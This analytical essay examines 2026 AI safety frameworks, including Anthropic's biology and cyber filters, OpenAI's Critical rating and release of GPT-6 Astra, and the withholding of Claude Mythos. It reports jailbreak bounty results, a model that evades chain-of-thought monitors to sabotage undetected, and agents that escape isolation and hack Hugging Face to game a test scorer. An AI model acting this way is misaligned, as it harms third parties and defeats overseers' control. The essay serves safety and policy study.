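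Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers life scientists versions of the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model of that name as the company's most capable for life sciences research and states that only vetted organisations can use it.

Vetting works because it makes malicious users rarer. Among a million anonymous users, ten may have bad intentions, but among a thousand checked laboratories there may be none, so Anthropic can accept a looser cut-off for them. Applicants must now prove that they are legitimate, which is easy for a large drug company but may be harder for a student, a new start-up or a scientist without an institution.

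Credentials don't prove good intentions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A programme that admitted anyone with a biology degree and a laboratory might have let such people in, so the checks on security and past conduct matter, as does monitoring after admission.

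### How well the filters work

The September cases are among the few pieces of evidence from real use. In the commentary *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) counts five of them and notes that no law required Anthropic to act. The cases show that people try to use Claude for research that could support a weapons programme, and that Anthropic sometimes stops them. But such research may have an innocent purpose, and the five known cases don't show how many others Anthropic missed.

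Most of the evidence comes from paid attackers. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a single approach that would make the 2025 prototype answer ten forbidden questions in detail, and nobody found one. The safeguards did worse in a public challenge in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that it had 339 participants and that four teams won money, one of them for getting past all eight levels with a universal method.

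The 2026 system did better. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, which failed on at least one of the eight test questions. That is about 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. However, experts outside the bounty programme fully broke an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A determined, well-funded group would resemble those experts more than a typical bounty hunter.

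A filter that skilled people can sometimes beat may still prevent a lot of harm. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project in which every step has to succeed. They assume that a novice with an unfiltered model has a 95% chance at each step. With the filter, based on their best attacker's results against the prototype, the novice gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one, which gives a 50% chance, the other 40%. The chance per step is then

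0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95¹⁰, about 60%, to 0.77¹⁰, about 7%.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the novice gets only one try. If the novice can notice a failed step and repeat it once, the chance of completing each step rises to 99.75% without the filter and about 94.7% with it. The chance of finishing ten steps becomes roughly 98% without the filter and 58% with it, so the filter still helps, but much less. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices could probably recover from some errors, and they offer the model only as an illustration.

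By October 2026, Anthropic's automated attack system had matched its bounty participants. The system lets the company test each new filter more often and more cheaply, and repair holes before anyone else finds them. But the match is evidence of how good the testing is, and a filter could still do badly on a good test. As AI models get better at finding holes, attackers will also be able to use them.

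### Wider access for most users, narrower access for biologists

Whether these safeguards enabled or limited beneficial use depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it would have withheld Fable 5, the filters let everyone outside biology use the model weeks or months earlier, and biologists lost nothing they would otherwise have had. If it would have released the model without safeguards, the filters deprived biologists of a powerful research tool. Given Anthropic's test results for Fable 5, the first comparison seems fairer. Which comparison is fairer for Opus 4 is less clear, because Anthropic turned on the filters without having established that the model needed them.

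Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own projects on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. So strict filters for the public are compatible with serious medical work by chosen partners. But six partnerships are a small part of biology, and we can't tell from them how much more other scientists would have done with the same access.

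The case therefore supports the claim that safeguards can take little time and, by 2026, little computing power. It gives less support to the claim that they take away little of AI's benefit, because Amodei expects many of the greatest benefits to come from biology and medicine, the fields where Anthropic's filters interfere most.

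## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its highest risk rating

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without ever publicly halting a training run under it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was tested more directly in 2026, when OpenAI gave at least three of its models the framework's highest risk rating, Critical, and then released them all. Whether the releases broke the framework's rules depends on what OpenAI had promised to do at that rating, a promise it had rewritten in April 2025.

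### The 2023 version

In December 2023 OpenAI named four kinds of danger it would track: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own, for instance by copying itself to other computers. It would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI would release a model only if its scores with safeguards were all medium or lower, and would develop it further only if they were all high or lower.

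Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that can plan and carry out serious cyberattacks rates critical without safeguards. OpenAI can train the model to refuse to help with attacks, add filters, and have testers try to get past these safeguards. If the testers still get help at the critical level, OpenAI has to stop making the model more capable. If they get help only at the high level, OpenAI may keep developing the model but may not release it. So even in 2023, OpenAI could eventually sell a model that rated critical without safeguards, but only after tests showed that the safeguards lowered its rating two levels, to medium, on the framework's written scale.

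Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the framework "guides the safe deployment of our most advanced AI models", and named gradual release as one of its foundations. This echoes Altman's argument that developers learn what is dangerous by releasing models in small steps. OpenAI did not claim there that following the framework takes no time, and it gave no figures for how much time it takes.

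In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz wrote that the 2023 document had exceeded his expectations but was vague in several places. He thought it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and didn't game the measurements. He also thought the critical thresholds were too high. A model just below critical would be rated high, so OpenAI could keep making it more capable.

### What changed in April 2025

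In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI simplified its risk ratings by dropping low and medium and keeping High and Critical. It now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI moved some less understood dangers, such as models copying themselves or deliberately underperforming on tests, into a separate research group. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

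The ratings also changed to describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. OpenAI now decides separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's management decides.

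Under these rules, a model can be on sale while rated Critical. The public benefits by learning how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed. But OpenAI no longer has to bring the model down to a defined level, and "sufficiently" is harder to check than "medium". The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this complaint about the safeguards against misuse, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice", though it approves of their general direction. It also describes the Critical threshold for cyberattacks as extremely high.

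The same essay also argues, in OpenAI's favour, that a company running a model on its own servers can withdraw it, and that small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract notice before anything catastrophic does. This is reasonable for most misuse, but withdrawing the model gives no protection if someone steals its weights, and little if the model itself does the damage before anyone reacts.

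### The clause about rivals

In the same revision, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributed the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

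There is a decent case for the clause. Suppose a rival offers anyone a model that explains how to attack a certain industrial controller. If OpenAI keeps blocking the same explanation, attackers and the engineers who want to protect the controller will both use the rival's model, so OpenAI's filter will stop few attacks and drive away legitimate users. The clause might also deter a rival from dropping its safeguards, because the rival would gain less if OpenAI could do the same.

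OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the one about overall risk is easy to meet if each company considers only the risk it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reckless rival has raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack to 3%. OpenAI relaxes a filter and estimates that this adds 0.2 percentage points, which it doesn't consider meaningful. If four other developers do the same, the chance reaches 4%, an increase of a third, although no company thinks it has made a meaningful difference. Current tests are also far too crude to detect a change of 0.2 points, so the estimate would be mostly judgement.

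Anthropic reasoned similarly about rivals when it withdrew its promise to pause. But OpenAI didn't invoke its clause when it announced the rating and release of GPT-6 Astra. It said the safeguards met its ordinary standard.

### Reports of shorter testing

Also in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model. GPT-4's testers had about six months, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The revised framework also relies more on automated tests, because OpenAI now updates its models more often.

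OpenAI's reply is plausible for tests with a fixed list of questions, which a computer can run overnight. It is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of yet, because people need time to explore to find them.

Dates from 2026 give some idea of what a short test can achieve. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, describes tests of how useful that model might be for biological misuse. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. It found that an early version, with the separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. (Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.)

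Outsiders found a weakness and OpenAI fixed it without a long delay, which is some evidence that safeguards can take little time. But SecureBio had eighteen days, and it might have found other weaknesses in six months.

### How OpenAI came to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework when a model reached Critical. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it complied with laws in California and the European Union, and stated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. It still linked to the 2025 version when it announced the Critical rating two weeks later, and it doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2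 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

A model reaches the Critical rating for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise a new attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

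On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the highest risk rating for Astra, a model it was still developing, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, but continued other work on the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September.

Part of the evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built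 an attack that let it run commands on a computer when a well-defended browser on that computer merely opened a file.

Outside results were strong but more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each of these groups. Neither model solved a challenge in the top group, called Elite.

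These results left room for argument about whether Astra could defeat "many" well-defended systems. OpenAI could have cited the Elite challenges to keep the model at High. To its credit, it chose the higher rating, although this brought extra requirements and unwelcome headlines.

### A delay of several weeks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule the rating out. The company wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over "the past several weeks" to strengthen its protections.

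The safeguards were therefore binding by the definition used here. But OpenAI didn't say when it would otherwise have released Astra, so the length of the delay is uncertain. Even if the model was ready for sale on the day of the first announcement, the suspicion that it was Critical delayed its release by at most about four weeks. OpenAI had also paused part of its training after its models hacked the company Hugging Face, which caused some of the disruption.

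The framework deserves some credit for the wait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites it as the reason Astra needed safeguards even for internal use, and OpenAI paused work that didn't comply. But the hacking incident had already given OpenAI a strong reason to tighten security, so it might have taken many of the same steps without any written rule.

Four weeks is a short time to prepare for a danger that the framework ranks above all others. OpenAI could move quickly partly because it had already released its first model rated High for cyberattacks in February and had strengthened its filters with each launch since. This fits the pattern in which a company does most of the safety work once and then reuses it. But the quick release could also mean that OpenAI's standard for "sufficiently" was easy to meet, and we can't tell from the speed which explanation is right.

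### Safeguards and access limits at release

OpenAI's protections had to deal with customers who want to attack someone and with a model that might do something harmful on its own.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, put filters around it and applied stricter limits to accounts that looked risky. In tests with prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, Astra would refuse all ten about 41% of the time, and Sol less than 1% of the time. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would still fail against a persistent attacker more often than not. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs the filters and account checks, which should stop many of the attempts that get past the model.

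OpenAI also restricted what most customers could do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model would help with defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, but not with creating attacks. OpenAI gave a small group of testers the advanced abilities first and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. As with Anthropic's biology filters, the specialists who could gain most from the new abilities faced the tightest limits. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

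OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop a task automatically, to guard against harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring inside the company took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Amodei reported about 5% for Anthropic's biological filters on some models, though the two systems do different jobs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring customers' use, but gives no number.

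Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted decoys to see whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol did so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

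The monitoring had also become less dependable. It relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to misbehave unprompted. It judged the safeguards sufficient for Astra, its most dangerous model to date, despite reporting that the monitoring had weakened.

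OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after its predecessor, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, which it intends for everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons, but rated only GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. Within eleven weeks, a Critical rating had gone from an emergency to part of an ordinary product launch, as OpenAI offered both models in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and to outside developers.

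### The UK institute's test of December 2026

On 1 December, the British government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), an outside test of the two models. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that testers can attack without harming anyone. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted weakness for models to find.

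Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

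The institute concluded that the results support the Critical rating, and they do closely fit one of the two ways to qualify, which is to carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target from a general goal. The main reservations are about how well defended the target was. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest that the model would beat this network at least three times in four, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do against other networks, or against one with people defending it.

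The test provides no evidence about whether OpenAI was right to release the models, because the institute switched off their cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra would have produced the same result however easy or hard its filters were to bypass. To test the product that customers use, skilled attackers would have to try to obtain a working attack through ordinary accounts, with every filter and monitor running.

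The result makes it more dangerous if the safeguards fail or someone steals the weights, because an attacker would then have a system that can break into a fairly secure network for less than $200.

### Whether the top rating worked as a stop

The Critical rating mainly set conditions for release. OpenAI stopped internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements, continued work that did, and released the model once its management judged the safeguards sufficient. The 2025 framework calls for halting development at Critical, but only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company can end the halt by writing the specification. OpenAI was still defining some of its new security requirements in August, when it already had the model.

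OpenAI made the important change to its rules in 2025, well before it had a model at this level, so it would be unfair to say it changed them to let Astra through. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could still have released Astra if the model had scored medium with its safeguards on, but it would have had to assign and defend that score, which it has not had to do since 2025.

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, announced in August 2026, deserves closer scrutiny because the company decided on it just as the highest risk rating began to cause delays. OpenAI said it aimed to go beyond the existing framework and cover training and release together, which might make the rules stricter.

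The rating for AI self-improvement will be a harder test. For cyberattacks, OpenAI could release the model and withhold its most dangerous abilities from most customers. If a later model reaches Critical for self-improvement, much of the danger will come from how OpenAI uses it in its own research, and limiting what customers can do won't remove that danger.

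## Claude Mythos, a model held back from general release in 2026

OpenAI released its first model rated Critical for cyberattacks about four weeks after it began to suspect that the model warranted that rating. Earlier that year, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos, a model with alarming hacking skills, from the public for longer, although its written policy didn't require this.

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Anthropic's *System card* for the model reports that staff then found it could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and could write exploits (working attacks) for them.

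On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 2 June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

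A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is as capable as the Mythos models, but at launch its filters passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave its vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the filters on hacking.

### Management's choice, not the policy's

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy confirms this. Version 3.0 sets four thresholds, for help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. None covers customers using a model to hack. Anthropic described the changes in a small April update as clarifications.

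Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not meet the conditions for one promise in the policy, which is to delay a "highly capable" model if no competitor is close. Amodei believes that Anthropic had a lead of several months, but "highly capable" refers to automating research, and the company concluded that the model wasn't close to doubling the pace of AI progress. Its technical staff thought the model made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic estimated would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. If it had decided the other way, the policy might have required a delay, though for reasons unrelated to hacking.

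The policy had some effect on Mythos Preview. Anthropic applied its biological weapons filters to the model, and it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed its assessment of risk. It published one on 7 April, after many partners had been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to meet even this requirement, and the criticism has some force if partner access counts as public deployment.

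The restriction is therefore evidence that Anthropic's managers were cautious, not that its written framework works. If anything, it shows a gap in the framework. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", which weakens the reply that its policy is reserved for catastrophes and that it was free to handle a lesser danger in another way. The danger was also foreseeable, since OpenAI's framework had covered cyberattacks since 2023. Under OpenAI's rules, a model like Mythos Preview would presumably have rated at least High and needed sufficient safeguards before release.

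The gap also mattered in June, when Anthropic decided that its new safeguards were good enough, because outsiders had no written standard to compare them with. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published that month, proposed a law requiring third-party testing of frontier models in four areas. The first area listed was cybersecurity, so Amodei was asking the government to require something his own company's policy had left out.

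### The length of the delay and other possible reasons for it

Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of its lead between February and June. He hasn't said how many weeks of that lead or how much revenue it lost.

Caution probably explains only part of the fifteen weeks between the internal release in February and the release of Fable 5. Staff received an early version, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the version partners received in April was much better at hacking than an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic would have needed some time to finish and test the model anyway. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the April announcement, so if caution was the only reason for waiting after April, it delayed general release by between nine and fifteen weeks.

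A shortage of computing power might explain part of the wait. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity. Mythos Preview may have been even harder to supply, since Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $10 for Fable 5. But Anthropic still launched Fable 5 in June despite the shortage, by selling it to customers who paid for what they used. It could have done the same with Mythos Preview in April at a higher price. The shortage would probably have limited a spring launch without preventing it.

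Sceptics suggested Anthropic wanted publicity. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who thought the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden" by describing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. The complaint about access was reasonable at first, but outsiders soon tested the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up in a field already improving quickly. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the attention, but it was also being cautious about a real danger.

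The restriction probably constrained Anthropic, but the company could afford it. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, although the public couldn't use its best model for most of that time.

### What Mythos Preview could do that other models couldn't

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI examined the two skills separately and found different results, and the difference affects how much the restriction achieved.

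For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at results for the early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

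The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners a lot of free computing to look for flaws, and they might have found many of the same ones by using as much computing with older models. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners on the code.

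On these results, restricting the model makes more sense than critics allowed. Defenders could already find many flaws with models that anyone could buy, while attackers would have gained a lot from a model unusually good at writing exploits. Exploits help defenders too, since a working one proves that a flaw is real. But the same results mean that Anthropic can't credit the model with everything its partners found, since some of it was probably due to the money and attention.

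### Why finding a flaw doesn't repair it

Anthropic reported in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Some partners fixed theirs quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Mozilla has paid engineers who know its code, but much of the internet also depends on open-source software that volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these open-source projects itself, and Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. By late May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, some of them unchecked, and the maintainers had patched 75.

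The number falls at each stage because people have to do most of the work after the model finds a flaw. Someone reproduces the problem, judges how bad it is, checks whether anyone has already fixed it and writes a report. The maintainer then designs a repair that doesn't break anything else, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Finally, every user has to install the new version. Until they do, attackers can exploit the flaw on their machines, and the published repair may show them where to look. Finding flaws ten times faster mostly makes the queue longer if the later stages don't speed up too. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

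In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release in detail. Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of patches: it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers had made repairs without announcing them, and the people who fix software were already overloaded.

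The first explanation can be checked against later figures. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, preserved the 22 May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the totals for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
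| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, so waiting did help, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in 164 days, a little over three a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without checking them first, and some will be false alarms. Anthropic also removed many duplicates in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable.

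In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a June analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity counted only 27 findings marked fixed in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual flaws. Anthropic had reported 97 patched flaws in May.

The difference may be partly due to record-keeping, since Anthropic had already announced 88 public advisories by then. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic then did not update the ledger until the project was nearly five months old. By either count, maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

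The May figures matter more than the November ones for judging the delay, because Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three weeks after the May update. By then, maintainers had probably patched little more than a hundred of the open-source flaws. The delay had given large partners like Mozilla time to make many repairs, but it had done much less for software that volunteers maintain.

### The filters on Fable 5

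Anthropic also used the time to build safeguards. In its May update, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5 with new safeguards that it called robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company moved from restricting such a model to selling one.

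Anthropic could move so fast partly because it made the filters very broad. It wrote that it had set them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but as with biology, that average is a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected, in this case security professionals. When the filter catches a request, Opus 4.8 still answers it, so most users lose less than they would with an outright refusal.

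Anthropic had planned to try the new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. This is a small-scale version of Altman's gradual release.

The test results were good but not conclusive. With its filters on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody was trying to get round the filters in that test. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known tricks on single requests, and the model complied with none of the harmful requests. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal method to get past the filters and didn't find one, but the UK institute made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic conceded that such methods are probably impossible to rule out, and said it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers first. To help catch them, it required customers to let it keep a record of their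 use for 30 days.

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an order that, by Anthropic's account, barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It wrote that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. On 30 June it announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026).

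The halt fits poorly with the strong version of the compatibility claim. Anthropic delayed the model for at least two months to make it safer, and the government still halted it for more than two weeks. An unfiltered release in April might have led to a longer halt. But a company can't count on its own precautions to prevent a halt, because governments may judge the danger differently.

### How long one company's restraint can matter

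Anthropic argued from the start that other developers would soon have models like Mythos Preview. It restricted access to the model to give defenders a head start. How long that head start lasts depends mainly on how soon its rivals build comparable models.

By that measure, the head start didn't end in June. If Fable 5's filters worked, attackers still couldn't use its hacking skills. Only vetted organisations had the unfiltered model. Holding back general release gained time to build the filters, and the continuing limits on Mythos gave defenders time to repair software. An attacker who couldn't get past the filters had to wait for another developer to release a similar model.

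According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matches Mythos at exploiting flaws. That was about six months after Project Glasswing launched. The timing fits well with Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, which implies that models on the trend would catch up around November. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra in September, but with limits on what most customers could do.

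Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of Chinese models, because it campaigns for export controls on chips. But the statement is somewhat more believable because it also weakens Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos. "Nearly matches" could still mean a difference in practice, particularly against well-defended targets.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic's restraint gave defenders about half a year. In that time, large companies could fix thousands of flaws in their own products, while open-source maintainers patched roughly 600 and fell further behind. Delaying Fable 5 longer would have helped little, because Anthropic did not control when GLM-5.3 came out. More money for the people who write patches might have helped more. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, alongside the $100 million in credits for using its model.

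## OpenAI's training pause after the 2026 Hugging Face incident

Anthropic restricted Mythos before anyone had used it for an attack, whereas OpenAI slowed its training in the summer of 2026 after its own models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI's case is directly relevant to the strong version of the compatibility claim because an accident delayed a developer's work.

### What happened in July

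In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the other agents and the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to communicate with each other and get online. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

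The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while trying to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected it to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version apparently didn't, so the attack gained them nothing.

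The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and reported no effect on its own customers' data. This harmed companies that had nothing to do with the test, but the harm fell far short of the "severe harm" that the Preparedness Framework covers.

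Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI runs tests like this one to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so the accident happened during the kind of safety work that frameworks call for. To measure a dangerous ability, a company has to let the model use it, and the measurement itself can cause harm if the test environment leaks.

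METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation, which excluded the company's planned fixes. The outside evidence about the attack is therefore good, but the evidence about the pause comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Two pauses in training

Press reports in August and September describe two different pauses.

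OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face incident. The company immediately stopped research work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could restart. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

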